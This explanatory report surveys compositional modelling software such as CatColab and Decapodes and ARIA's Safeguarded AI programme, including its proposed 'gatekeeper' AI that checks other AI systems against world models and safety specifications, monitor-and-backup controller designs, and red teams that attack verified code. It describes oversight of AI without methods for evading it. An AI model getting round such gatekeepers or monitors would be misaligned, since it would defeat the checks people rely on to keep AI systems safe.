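Epidemic models usually ignore space, but heat, water and air vary from place to place. Decapodes, developed mainly at the University of Florida, handles equations of this kind. Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, gives the heat equation as an example:

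```
heat_eq = @decapode begin
    u::Form0
    k::Constant
    ∂ₜ(u) == k * Δ(u)
end
```

Here u is the temperature, ∂ₜ gives its rate of change, and Δ compares the temperature at each point with that of its surroundings. Decapodes stores the equation as a diagram, in the same kind of database that Catlab uses for Petri nets. To simulate it, the software divides space into a mesh and replaces Δ with arithmetic on neighbouring points. Suppose three points on a rod, a metre apart, have temperatures of 20, 50 and 20 degrees. At the middle point, Δ gives 20 − 2 × 50 + 20 = −60. If k is 0.1 square metres an hour, that point cools at 6 degrees an hour.

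The label `Form0` is a type. Decapodes uses discrete exterior calculus, which stores different kinds of quantities on different parts of the mesh, such as temperatures at points and flows along edges. The types determine which operations make sense.

Cuffaro's main example is Klausmeier's model of plants on a dry hillside. One part describes the surface water w and the other the plant biomass n:

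- ∂w/∂t = a − w − wn² + downhill flow
- ∂n/∂t = wn² − mn + spread of plants

where a is the rainfall and m is the rate at which plants die. The software joins the two parts by identifying their variables. It has no rates to add, because each part governs a different variable. If plants and water are spread evenly and nothing changes, the second equation gives wn = m, and the first then gives a = m/n + mn. The right-hand side is never less than 2m, so an even cover of plants can survive only if a is at least 2m. Neither part contains this threshold.

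Some of the work on Decapodes was part of ASKEM, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA for automating scientific modelling. Carlson (2025) reports in *CatColab 0.2* that a large part of a quarter's work on CatColab went into ASKEM, specifically into composing models with partial differential equations. A user could draw the equations in CatColab, send them to Decapodes and get back an animation, for instance of vortices in a fluid. The connection was complicated to set up, and Carlson expected few readers to try it.

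Cuffaro writes that this first version had no proper way to express operations with several inputs and didn't let users join systems of equations. By July 2026 a new version had dealt with both problems, but CatColab didn't yet check the types in these equations because the theory for doing so was unfinished. So CatColab itself wouldn't catch an equation that adds a flow to a temperature.

### CatColab and its releases

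A user of CatColab starts by choosing a logic, such as Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams or database schemas. The logic specifies which kinds of thing a model may contain and how they may relate. The developers define each logic by a double theory, a description in terms of double categories, so they can add a new logic without writing a new program. The user then builds a model in a shared notebook and runs analyses that may draw, simulate or export it.

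Causal loop diagrams, one of the simplest logics, have variables and two kinds of link, positive and negative. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives a predator-prey example in which more prey means more predators and more predators mean fewer prey. A user can import this small model twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, and merge the two copies of "rabbits". The result has three variables and four links. It also has an indirect effect that neither copy of the small model has, in which more foxes mean fewer rabbits and therefore more grass.

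The main additions came in these releases:

| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | February 2025 | accounts and sharing, data for a given schema, link to Decapodes |
| 0.4 | January 2026 | Petri nets, random simulation, reachability checks, first composition of models |
| 0.5 | March 2026 | composition of Petri nets, display of the generated equations, export to SQL databases |
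| 0.6 | June 2026 | composition of stock-flow diagrams, polynomial differential equations, edit history |

*CatColab v0.6* (Topos Institute, 2026) reports that, with this release, every logic supports composition by shared variables and CatColab can draw the wiring diagram of a composed model. The release also connected CatColab to a server that runs AlgebraicJulia, though at first only for a proof of concept. Topos Institute had announced no later release on its blog by the end of November 2026.

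The random simulation in version 0.4 was CatColab's first analysis to involve chance, and it can change a forecast. The earlier epidemic example starts with 1,000 susceptible people and one infected person, who infects others at a rate of 0.5 a day and goes to hospital at a rate of 0.2 a day. Under the differential equations the outbreak always grows, but in the random simulation it dies out early with a probability of about 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent.

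The reachability check for Petri nets is the closest to a safety proof of the analyses in these releases. The release notes list no analysis that outputs a certificate for another program to check.

### Rebuilding a published model

In January 2026, Tim Hosgood of the Topos Institute ran a workshop with Nina Fefferman and Mary Lou Zeeman, who helped build a 2023 model of how the immune system responds to respiratory viruses. The model has six equations, for viruses, healthy cells, infected cells, interferons, B-cells and antibodies. Hosgood turned the equations into a diagram with 13 processes so that the scientists could point to anything that looked wrong (Hosgood 2026, *Why build a categorical model?*).

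Under ordinary mass action, a standard Petri net has one rate constant per transition, which is too few for the published equations of viral infection. When a virus infects a cell, these equations subtract βVT from the viruses and β′VT from the healthy cells. Version 0.5 of CatColab added a setting that allows a separate rate constant for each arc, but a modeller who uses it loses the guarantee that the total stays the same.

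Another difficulty was that one term in the published equation for B-cells can be read in two ways. The term m₁V(1 − B) looks like one process that slows down as B grows, but its expanded form, m₁V − m₁VB, looks like two opposing processes. Both give the same differential equation but different random models. Suppose m₁V is 10 and B is 0.9. The single process then happens once per unit of time on average, while the opposing processes happen 10 and 9 times. The average net change is 1 in both cases, but if the events are independent, its variance is 1 in the first case and 19 in the second. A set of differential equations therefore doesn't determine a random model, so someone who knows the biology has to choose which processes to include.

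Hosgood worked largely by hand and reports frequent mistakes in turning the diagram into equations. On one slide, for example, infection adds healthy cells and removes infected ones, the reverse of the published model. Version 0.5 prevents such mistakes by generating the equations from the diagram. Two processes still didn't fit Hosgood's final diagram: the growth of healthy cells and the activation of B-cells. Polynomials describe both, so the logic for differential equations in version 0.6 can express them.

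### Checking data against a schema

CatColab can also hold data. Ink & Switch's *changing the frame* describes a demonstration with US airline records, in which a language model proposes a structure for the data and a type checker tests it. The records are in three tables, for tickets, markets and coupons. A ticket covers a whole itinerary, a market covers one direction of it, and a coupon covers a single flight. Each coupon refers to its market and its ticket, and each market refers to its ticket.

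The user can add the rule that going from a coupon to its market and then to that market's ticket must lead to the coupon's own ticket. If a coupon lists ticket 8 but its market belongs to ticket 7, the checker reports an error. Once the rule holds, the coupon's ticket column is redundant and the user can delete it. The language model was good at suggesting such rules, and many, though not all, held for the data. This arrangement suits a fallible assistant because the checker rejects any rule that the data violate. But a rule that every existing record satisfies may still be a coincidence, so people have to decide which rules future data should follow.

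### A comparison from outside category theory

ULTIMATE, a framework from the University of York, links probabilistic models of different kinds, such as discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains and Markov decision processes, by using results computed from one model as parameters of another. It doesn't use category theory.

ULTIMATE finds the dependencies between models, solves the models in order where it can, and jointly solves those whose dependencies form a loop. For example, suppose one model gives the fraction of time a pump is available as a = 1 − 0.02s, where s is the number of times it starts per hour, because frequent starts wear it out. A model of the controller gives s = 5 − 4a, because an unreliable pump needs more restarts. Neither model can be solved first, but solving the two equations together gives a ≈ 0.978 and s ≈ 1.09.

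This way, the software doesn't have to examine the models' joint states, but each model receives only a few numbers from the other. If hot weather both wears out the pump and makes people draw more water, a single average for availability doesn't show that the pump tends to fail when demand is highest. Joining two Petri nets preserves such connections but produces a larger model.

The tools differ in how they treat chance and in what they can prove:

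| Software | Probability | Proofs and certificates |
|---|---|---|
| AlgebraicPetri | random simulation | type assignments, which can prove that a total is constant |
| StockFlow | mainly differential equations | none |
| Decapodes | none built in | none |
| CatColab | random simulation of Petri nets | reachability checks, without certificates |
| ULTIMATE | computes probabilities and averages | results from model checking |

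Use outside the developers' circle is limited. Topos Institute's *Collaborative modelling* describes work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University to adapt AlgebraicJulia for managing engineering projects. *AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl* (Patterson, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from the University of Trento and the company Beacon Biosignals, among others.

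In July 2025, two teams of people who had experienced homelessness each spent up to two hours in Saskatoon, Canada, drawing a causal loop diagram of what drives it. Nathaniel Osgood, whose laboratory ran the event, is also one of the developers of StockFlow. He planned to use CatColab to find the feedback loops in each diagram, and then in the two combined once the software could compose them (Osgood, 2025). CatColab gained that ability in January 2026.

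## What did the Safeguarded AI programme ask for, and what has it delivered?

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's £59 million programme for building formal world models and proving things about them. It helped fund several results in the earlier sections, including the double operadic theory of systems. When the programme began in 2024, its director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a world model and a safety specification to check what other AI systems do. ARIA divided the work into three parts: the modelling language and its software, machine learning to help write models and proofs, and applications in areas such as energy and healthcare.

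ARIA started with the theory of the language. In its April 2024 call for proposals, ARIA explained that most of the programme depended on progress in this work.

### The requirements

The call lists what the eventual language, or family of languages, should be able to do:

- **Systems:** represent many, if not all, of more than twenty kinds of system, including Petri nets, differential equations with and without noise, Markov processes, games with several players, Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs.
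- **Uncertainty:** combine probability, nondeterminism and partiality, which means that a process may fail to return a result.
- **Composition:** let one system set another's parameters, join systems at a shared boundary, and switch a system between modes.
- **Relations between models:** state and verify that one model simulates another exactly, coarse-grains it, or stays within a certain distance of it.
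- **Certificates:** check at least two kinds of certificate, with room to add more.
- **Neural networks:** handle a network of 10⁸ parameters without treating it as a black box.
- **Version control:** turn a small change to a component into a small change to the whole system and its proof.

ARIA wrote that the language "should" meet the requirements on uncertainty, composition and version control, but only that it "could" meet the others.

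ARIA wanted to certify claims that hold for every permitted case and that use "and" and "or" to combine inequalities between probabilities at different times. For the water tank, such a claim might be that for every starting level between 44 and 58 litres, either the tank is empty at minute 60 with probability at most 0.001, or an alarm is on at minute 50 with probability at least 0.99. A richer logic of time was optional.

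The requirement on neural networks is mainly about reasoning, since storing 10⁸ four-byte parameters takes only 400 megabytes. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and ARIA wanted the language to expose this structure. But even 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ on/off combinations, and a network of 10⁸ parameters typically has many thousands of units.

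The language also had to describe controllers in which a network is only one part. In a simplex architecture, for example, a learned controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler backup takes over. A tank might have a learned controller that saves electricity and a backup that turns the pump off whenever the reading passes 90 litres.

ARIA was "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". It wanted short, exact descriptions of many kinds of system, even if computing with them was slow. Much of the theory in the earlier sections fits this priority, because it gives a joined model an exact meaning without making it easy to analyse.

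The call offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, spread over 10 to 16 awards, with an estimated £1.9 million for a second year. ARIA did not expect any one team to meet the whole list. It asked applicants to pick a problem that the full language might depend on and to define success precisely enough for a proof assistant. It also planned to survey the researchers twice a year about one another's work and to consider whether other teams were using each team's results. One lead author would then use the separate solutions to write a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages.

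### Twenty-two theory projects

ARIA eventually listed 22 projects, more than the call had planned for. They fall roughly into six groups:

| Approach | Project leads | Aim | A published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| systems and categories | Myers; Capucci; Gambino; Corfield; Master and Mihejevs | a common theory of systems, the maps between them and the logics that describe them | certified lenses |
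| algebra of probability | Staton; Zanasi; Bonchi; Sobociński | exact rules for joining and comparing uncertain processes | named Knightian choices |
| probabilistic programs | Kammar; Silva; Yoshida; Rajani and Orchard | languages and types for proving claims about random programs | quasi-Borel spaces |
| certificates | Abate; Giacobbe; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Gogioso | proofs about systems that contain learned components | supermartingales from reinforcement learning |
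| models of behaviour | Calinescu; Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos; Rosas | descriptions of systems with several processes, modes or levels of detail | the ULTIMATE framework |
| learning theory | Kosoy | guarantees for agents with imprecise beliefs | regret bounds for robust decisions |

Members of the funded teams produced all of these results, but quasi-Borel spaces date from 2017 and are the starting point of Kammar's project, not a result of it.

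Some other projects address gaps described earlier. Hadzihasanovic is developing Petri nets whose places and transitions change when the system enters a new mode, a feature that ARIA's requirements on composition call for. Komendantskaya and Atkey want a single logic that connects a neural network's specification with that of the machine it controls. Gogioso set out to adapt algorithms from quantum simulation to calculations with large networks of arrays, where the order of the steps can determine whether a calculation is feasible.

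By November 2025 ARIA had marked seven projects as closed: those of Kammar, Zanasi, Kosoy, Yoshida, Silva, Gogioso, and Master and Mihejevs. The other 15 were active, and ARIA still listed them all that way in August 2026. The seven probably closed because the first phase of funding ended in September 2025. A closed project hasn't necessarily failed. Zanasi's, for example, aimed to find complete rules for string diagrams of probabilistic processes, and in 2025 Sarkis and Zanasi published such rules for circuits with unknown bits.

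ARIA also let researchers change their problem if the original one proved unsuitable. The title of Kavvos's project, for instance, changed from "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models" to "Event Structures as World Models".

### Software and interfaces

In February 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to turn the theory into usable software. Projects would last 27 months for the backend, which stores models and checks proofs, and 30 months for the user interface.

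ARIA also wanted the backend to return a counterexample or a useful error message when a proof check fails, and it wanted the category-theoretic operations that merge models to run on graphics processors. Another possible task was to package a neural controller and its backup as a program that reliably computes the same function the verifier checked. This would address the risk, described earlier, that an engineer verifies one version of a network and runs another. All the software has to be open source.

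ARIA publishes its larger contracts every quarter. The first five below are in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September, and the last is in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June:

| Recipient | Sum | Length in months |
|---|---|---|
| Obsidian Systems | £3,998,455 | 27 |
| Ink & Switch | £3,202,021 | 42 |
| HASH | £3,039,947 | 30 |
| Topos Research UK | £1,439,364 | 27 |
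| Topos Institute | £1,140,529 | 27 |
| Adjoint Labs | £574,961 | 21 |

These records include the programme's name but not the part of it that each contract belongs to. Four of the contracts have exactly the lengths specified in the February call. If all six belong to the software work, they account for about £13.4 million of the £14.2 million.

Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* describes three projects. GAIOS is a shared working environment for people and language models on safety-critical tasks. Geolog is a way of storing encrypted data so that many users can edit it at once and audit the changes. Clearcut provides collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians.

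HASH, a software company, leads the interface work. It has built Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. In a separate project on pharmaceutical supply chains, HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, according to ARIA. HASH wants its platform to provide probabilistic proofs of safety, and says it is still working towards this.

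The February call set a decision point after 12 months, when ARIA would stop any project without a viable way forward. For the contracts signed between July and September 2025, that point came in the summer or early autumn of 2026. ARIA's programme page in November 2026 did not report the outcome.

### Changes of course

The programme's largest planned award was a single £18 million grant for machine learning, almost a third of its budget. Applications were due by 1 October 2025. The winner would have trained AI systems to write world models in the new language and to search for proofs, and would have developed ways to train controllers that can be certified. ARIA had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

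ARIA cancelled the award before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected nobody. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models, showed the same trend. He therefore expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive soon without a dedicated research team.

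Claude Code's success at specifying programs and proving them correct, described earlier, supports this judgement. But it does not show whether AI can build a sound model of a physical system, which the cancelled research would also have addressed.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the language and its software, and widened their purpose. The original toolkit was for controlling physical systems, while the new one is also meant for verifying software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents and organising less formal knowledge. Dalrymple saw a further benefit in releasing it openly, because AI companies could train models on its proof-checking tasks, where a model has to prove that its code is correct in every case, not just pass a set of tests.

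ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had proved wrong. ARIA gives a related reason in the May 2026 thesis. It now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so it aims to make society more resilient instead.

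By the time ARIA published the new thesis, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. She had helped run the programme since before its launch. Dalrymple became its technical advisor. ARIA told the teams working on the language and software that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

### A common substrate for many languages

In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA aims for a "common substrate" in which people can define, combine and refine specialised modelling languages. An epidemiologist could keep using Petri nets and an engineer could keep using differential equations, and the substrate would define how their models fit together. ARIA argues that building the toolkit around any one existing language would limit what people could model. It expects category theory to supply the common structure, because Petri nets, circuits, string diagrams and the syntax trees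 of programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense.

ARIA also wants to drop every restriction on a system's set of possible states except σ-compactness, which means that a sequence of compact pieces covers the set. Roughly, a piece is compact if, for any chosen accuracy, finitely many sample points can approximate all of it. The real line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it.

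The temperature along a rod is a harder case, because each state is a whole curve. If we measure the distance between two curves by their largest difference in temperature, the set of all continuous curves isn't σ-compact. It becomes σ-compact if we allow only curves whose steepness has some limit, however high. Curves driven by random noise can be too jagged to have such a limit and need a looser restriction. Equations for heat and fluids can therefore fit ARIA's condition, but the language has to specify which curves count as states.

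Specifications in the new thesis may compare the AI system with doing nothing. Suppose a town has a 1 percent chance of a flood each year whatever the controller of its water system does. No controller could satisfy a rule that the chance must stay below 0.1 percent, but a harmless one could satisfy a rule that it may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance. Checking the second rule requires a world model that also predicts what would happen without the controller.

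### Cybersecurity first

The first applications under the new thesis are in cybersecurity. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (June 2026), Ammann argues that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to distribute each fix. A proof can instead rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The obstacle has been the amount of work required. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Ammann expects AI to reduce this work considerably. Dalrymple had earlier also argued for starting with software because results come faster than in physical systems.

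ARIA opened a call for proposals in May 2026, and by November it was funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The project teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break what they have verified.

Ammann acknowledges that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, as bugs in a version of zlib that had been proved correct showed. The attacking team in ARIA's projects should help find such errors.

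These projects will test how well AI can produce large proofs and how well the software can check them. They will reveal less about the modelling language, because a program already has exact rules, and verifying one rarely requires the probability that a relay is stuck or a range for a sensor's error rate.

### Requirements and results

The table compares ARIA's 2024 list with the theory and software in the earlier sections:

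| Required | Shown in theory | Working in software |
|---|---|---|
| more than twenty kinds of system | one framework covers Petri nets, many differential equations, automata and Markov decision processes | CatColab handles Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams and polynomial equations; ULTIMATE handles several kinds of Markov model |
| probability, nondeterminism and partiality | named unknowns combine probability with nondeterminism; partial Markov categories allow failure | IMP, a prototype for discrete values |
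| three ways to compose | exact rules for shared boundaries and for inputs and outputs; work on changes of mode continues | CatColab merges shared variables; ULTIMATE passes results between models |
| simulation, coarse-graining and approximation | maps between systems; complete rules for distances between finite kernels | Imandra compares two versions of a SysML model |
| at least two kinds of certificate | certified lenses; several kinds of supermartingale | separate checkers for Alethe proofs, Lean proofs and neural certificates |
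| networks of 10⁸ parameters, open to analysis | no new semantics needed, since a network is a continuous function | TorchLean gives networks an exact meaning in Lean, but has not shown this requirement met at full size |
| version control for models and proofs | contracts show which proofs survive a change | CatColab keeps an edit history; KeYmaera X reuses proofs of components |

Imandra, TorchLean, KeYmaera X and most of the certificate checkers come from outside the programme. Without them, the right-hand column would contain little on proofs. The programme's own software is strongest at building and joining models.

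The theory covers more of ARIA's list, but in pieces that don't yet fit together. Lynch and colleagues left two cases open in their theory of how systems behave over time, and both are on the list: Markov automata, which mix probability with nondeterminism, and continuous-time Markov chains. Named unknowns work only for finite sets of outcomes, and certified lenses can't yet express that each component may fail once in a thousand steps.

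Several of these gaps affect a fairly ordinary version of the water tank. Suppose the level changes continuously, the relay sticks at random, and the sensor's false-alarm rate is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.10. Separate results from the programme deal with each feature, but to prove a bound on the chance of an overflow, an engineer would need a semantics that covers all three and a certificate that works in it.

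### The reference definition

The dissertation-length definition was supposed to bring such pieces together. Under the 2024 plan, ARIA would choose the lead author after the first phase of funding, and the author would deliver the definition in the second phase, due to end in September 2026.

ARIA still listed the definition among its aims in May 2026. The planned document would contain the formal semantics, the operations for composing models, a data format that supports version control, and a library of theorems about which properties still hold after models are composed. In late September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* described the document as the "intended output" of the theory projects, so ARIA did not yet consider it finished.

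The delay also affects the software teams, because their original task was to implement the language that the theorists defined. In the meantime, they can build storage, editing tools and interfaces to existing proof checkers, but they can't write a type checker for the common language without at least a draft of its rules.

ARIA has compared the result it hopes for with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases. Codd's model describes data as tables and defines a small set of operations on them, and the query language SQL grew out of it. ARIA wants a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its heaviest users. Codd's task was easier, because the rows of a table don't change continuously or at random.

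The programme is due to end in late 2027. The contracts of Obsidian Systems and the two Topos organisations end between October and December of that year, counting from the dates they were signed. By then ARIA wants an open toolkit that people outside the programme can use, and verified systems that have withstood attack. Ink & Switch, which has a stake in the programme's success, thinks the programme will probably miss some of its goals but expects the software components to be useful anyway. ARIA has not yet decided who will maintain the components after the funding stops.

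## Is one common language for all models the right aim?

Engineers already have Modelica, Petri nets, Lean and dozens of other languages, so ARIA's reference definition is worth finishing only if a common language would add something to them. ARIA's common substrate would still let people write in their own specialised notations.

### What a common substrate would add

A full model of the water tank might contain a software controller, water that moves continuously, a relay that sticks at random and a neural network that forecasts demand. Each part has a language that suits it, and someone has to translate wherever two parts meet. Translating each of ten languages directly into every other takes 10 × 9 = 90 translations, but only 20 are needed if each language has one translation into a common language and one out of it. Strata, a framework that Amazon is building for reasoning about programs,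 uses a central language for a similar reason. Connecting M languages to N analyses then takes N + M pieces of software instead of N × M.

A common substrate would also give refinement a single definition. The usual definitions relate two models of the same kind. Suppose an engineer has proved that a tank never overflows in a model that tabulates its level every minute, and wants to apply the proof to a differential equation for the same tank. The engineer has to define what it means for the equation to refine the table, including what the level may do between minutes. If every team writes its own definition, other teams can't easily reuse the proof. ARIA wants proofs to pass between organisations, for instance from a vendor to a regulator. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system the vendor is offering.

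### The comparison with relational databases

ARIA's model for this is Edgar Codd's work of 1970. Codd objected that programs depended on how a computer stored its data. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* describes a database of parts and projects that could have five different file structures. A program that lists the parts for project "alpha" and is written for one of these structures fails on at least three of the others. If the data are in tables, and the program specifies the answer instead of how to find it, the program still works when the storage changes.

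Codd's paper didn't explain how to implement this, and critics thought that nobody could do it efficiently. Stonebraker and Hellerstein recount in *What Goes Around Comes Around* that two systems of the 1970s proved the critics wrong, with optimisers that could plan queries as well as all but the best programmers.

An optimiser depends on the exact laws of the small algebra behind the tables. Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers, 10,000 parts (100 of them red) and 100,000 records of who supplies what. To find the suppliers of red parts, a program could examine all trillion combinations of a supplier, a part and a record. It could also pick out the red parts first and look up the roughly 1,000 records that mention them. The laws guarantee that both plans give the same answer, so the optimiser can choose the faster one.

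Modelling languages have some of this. String diagrams obey exact laws, and the treewidth algorithm described earlier uses them to find an efficient order of calculation, but only for discrete models. Nothing comparable seems to exist for models that mix differential equations, chance and unknown probabilities. The algebra is also harder to learn. Stonebraker and Hellerstein report that database administrators couldn't understand functional dependencies, the idea that some columns of a table determine others. Double categories are much harder to understand, although most users of a finished tool might never see one.

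The commercial need for better databases was obvious. According to IBM's *The relational database*, mainframes cost hundreds of dollars a minute to run, and specialists often had to write an entire program to retrieve one piece of information. Today there is a similar need in software. AI agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and nobody was formally verifying the result, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026) pointed out in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

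Demand for formal models of physical systems is weaker. Wolchover (2026) reports in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that StockFlow has not yet spread among epidemiologists. Applied category theorists have made no progress in climate science either, partly because existing models work well enough. ARIA lists both fields among its possible applications.

Relational databases were also lucky that their main rivals ran only on IBM machines, which left them alone in the market for a popular new computer, the VAX. The debate ended in 1984, when IBM announced a relational product for its main business computers. IBM had first tried to put a relational interface on top of its older database, IMS, but gave up because the semantics didn't fit. A substrate meant to host existing modelling languages could run into the same problem. Stonebraker and Pavlo, in *What Goes Around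 Comes Around... And Around*, find that the relational model still dominates and that SQL absorbed the best ideas of its challengers. An established language could absorb ARIA's best ideas in the same way.

### The price of expressiveness

The more systems a language can describe, the more questions about them no program can always answer. One example is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as "pump on" and "pump off", and continuous variables that follow a different rule in each mode. If the only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed and can be reset to zero, a program can always determine which states are reachable. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proves that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, makes this question undecidable.

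A stopwatch is an ordinary thing to want in a model. For example, if the tank's pump needs a service after 500 hours of running, the model needs a stopwatch to count those hours.

Henzinger and colleagues also found a larger class for which an algorithm exists. In each mode, every variable changes at a rate within a fixed range, and the variable must be reset to a new value whenever that range changes. The water tank is outside this class because its level doesn't jump to a new value when the pump switches, even though its range changes from rising by 2 to 6 litres a minute with the pump on to falling by 0 to 4 with the pump off.

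Limiting the question to a fixed period helps only for some models. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that the question is then decidable without the restarts, provided that no variable ever decreases. The tank's level does decrease. An engineer could replace it with two totals that only grow, the water pumped and the water drawn, but the controller would then have to compare them. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) notes that such comparisons make the question undecidable again. Even for models that qualify, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

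None of this makes the tank itself hard to verify. Undecidability rules out a program that gives the right answer for every model of a certain kind, but someone can still find a proof for a particular model, and a computer can check it. ARIA relies on this when it asks for certificates.

The reply has two limits. First, whatever kind of program-checkable certificate a language accepts, some safe stopwatch models have none. If they all had one, a computer could search for a certificate and for a route to an accident at the same time, and one search would always succeed. That would decide whether any given stopwatch model is safe, which is impossible. Second, checking a certificate can be undecidable too. If a barrier function and the system's equations are polynomials, a program can always determine whether the barrier's conditions hold. If they may also contain sines, no program can do so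 in every case, and the certificate has to include a full proof.

A language can also keep some fragments tractable. Amazon designed Cedar, its language for access rules, so that solvers can always settle certain questions about a set of rules. Planning researchers look for similar restrictions. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a program can determine whether a planning problem with timed actions is unsolvable if no action may overlap with another run of itself. A common language could record which fragment each component belongs to, but the fragment would have to be determined again for every joined model. For example, two components with ordinary clocks stay in the decidable class when joined, but adding the pump's meter takes the whole model out of it.

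### Does category theory earn its cost?

Critics have long complained that category theory takes engineers more effort than it is worth. *Why mathematics needs engineering* (2016) objects that strict category theory restricts composition unnecessarily by giving every arrow one fixed source and one fixed target. For example, a function that returns levels between 0 and 100 can't be composed with one that accepts any real number until someone inserts a conversion between them.

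Others doubt how well category theory works in practice. In the forum discussion *ACT pedagogy and hype (cross post)* (Downes, 2024), Patrick Nicodemus wrote that category theory has a strong record in topology and programming languages, but that there is less evidence that it works in engineering or systems modelling. In *Applied category theory*, Cook calls many reported applications "post hoc glosses", but has used category theory on real projects and found that it catches errors much as dimensional analysis does.

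Some advocates of category theory admit that its usefulness can be hard to explain and slow to arrive. *The Mathematical Specification of the Statebox Language* (2019) says, after a long chapter of definitions, that it is difficult at that stage to explain why they are useful. Baez wrote in the 2024 discussion that it took 10 years of work with mathematicians, computer scientists and epidemiologists to start helping people create useful software. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) gives the usual defence, that category theory promises to unify different models and to scale. In *Applied Category Theory for Modeling*, Baez presents it as a complement to other modelling techniques, not a replacement. That seems right, since the joined epidemic models still needed an ordinary solver to produce a forecast.

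The most specific criticism comes from Evan Patterson, one of CatColab's developers. In February 2026 he proposed changing CatColab in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, because many quantitative models "cannot be usefully seen as categories". CatColab had treated every model as a category or something similar, so the arrows in a model had to compose. Composition suits causal loop diagrams, such as the earlier one with an indirect link from foxes to grass, but not differential equations. In the earlier epidemic model, S and I together contribute βSI to the rate of change of I, and I contributes ηI to the rate of change of H. If these contributions composed, S and I would together contribute to the rate of change of H, but the equation for H contains no such term.

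Patterson's remedy still uses double theories to define each language, but no longer requires arrows inside a model to compose. A model of differential equations is then a set of variables and a set of contributions. Two models still join at shared variables by pooling their contributions. The approach extends to equations with exponentials or sines, and to stock-flow diagrams with arbitrary formulas. It also needs little new code, which is much of its appeal.

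So the critics were right about many individual models, but category theory can still organise the languages. It is less clear whether it is the best tool for that. Patterson writes that countless other logical systems could describe such models and sees no reason to think this one "intrinsically privileged". A common substrate would also need general ways to translate models from one language to another. Patterson sketches a method for turning graphs into differential equations, but notes that nobody has yet studied the theory of such translations for double theories.

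Notation is another cost. Patterson (2026), in *0004 Internal languages for models*, compares two ways to write the same small calculation:

- with variables: h(f(x, y), g(x))
- without variables: (Δ × 1) · (1 × σ) · (f × g) · h

Here Δ copies x and σ swaps two values. The second style works for any categorical structure, but it is hard to read. Designing a notation with variables for a new structure is often a research problem. If no general method works, Patterson's fallback is to design a separate notation for each language in CatColab, which is the kind of work a common substrate was meant to avoid.

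### Three alternatives

One alternative is to write models as libraries in a general proof assistant. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that Lean is the tool for this, with "no comparable alternative". Lean's mathematical library has passed 1.6 million lines. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that Lean proofs at Amazon cover privacy guarantees, compilation for AI chips and the protocols that keep databases from losing data. The Amazon proofs are mostly about software. Lean can define a Petri net and a differential equation and check proofs about both, but someone still has to write the rule for joining them. ARIA's theorists are working on such rules and could publish them as a Lean library.

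Another option is to keep separate languages and verify the translations between them. De Moura's *Lean* describes Waimea, a verified compiler for Amazon's Trainium chips with about 200,000 lines of Lean. The specification of the chip's instructions changes several times a week, so the proofs need constant maintenance. That effort makes sense for a translation that a company uses every day, but would be hard to justify for every pair of modelling languages. Strata needs fewer translations because it has a central language, called its core. Programs in Python, Java and JavaScript are translated through an intermediate language into the core, which generates conditions for a solver to prove. Strata's core is a working common language for software and distributed systems, but it wasn't built for models of water or disease.

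Engineers could also give formal semantics to the languages they already use, so nobody would have to learn a new modelling language. This approach has supported a demanding proof about the aircraft data link, using SysML v2 and Isabelle. However, the formal semantics covers only part of SysML v2, Modelica's standard is still in prose, and neither language gives models a probabilistic meaning.

### What capable AI agents change

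ARIA thinks that AI agents strengthen the case for a common substrate. Amar Hadzihasanovic, one of its funded researchers, told Wolchover that when category theorists offer to rebuild a model, people ask how long it will take. The time matters less if agents do the rebuilding. The researchers who favour Lean also think that AI has made formal methods practical, but they want agents to use a language that already exists.

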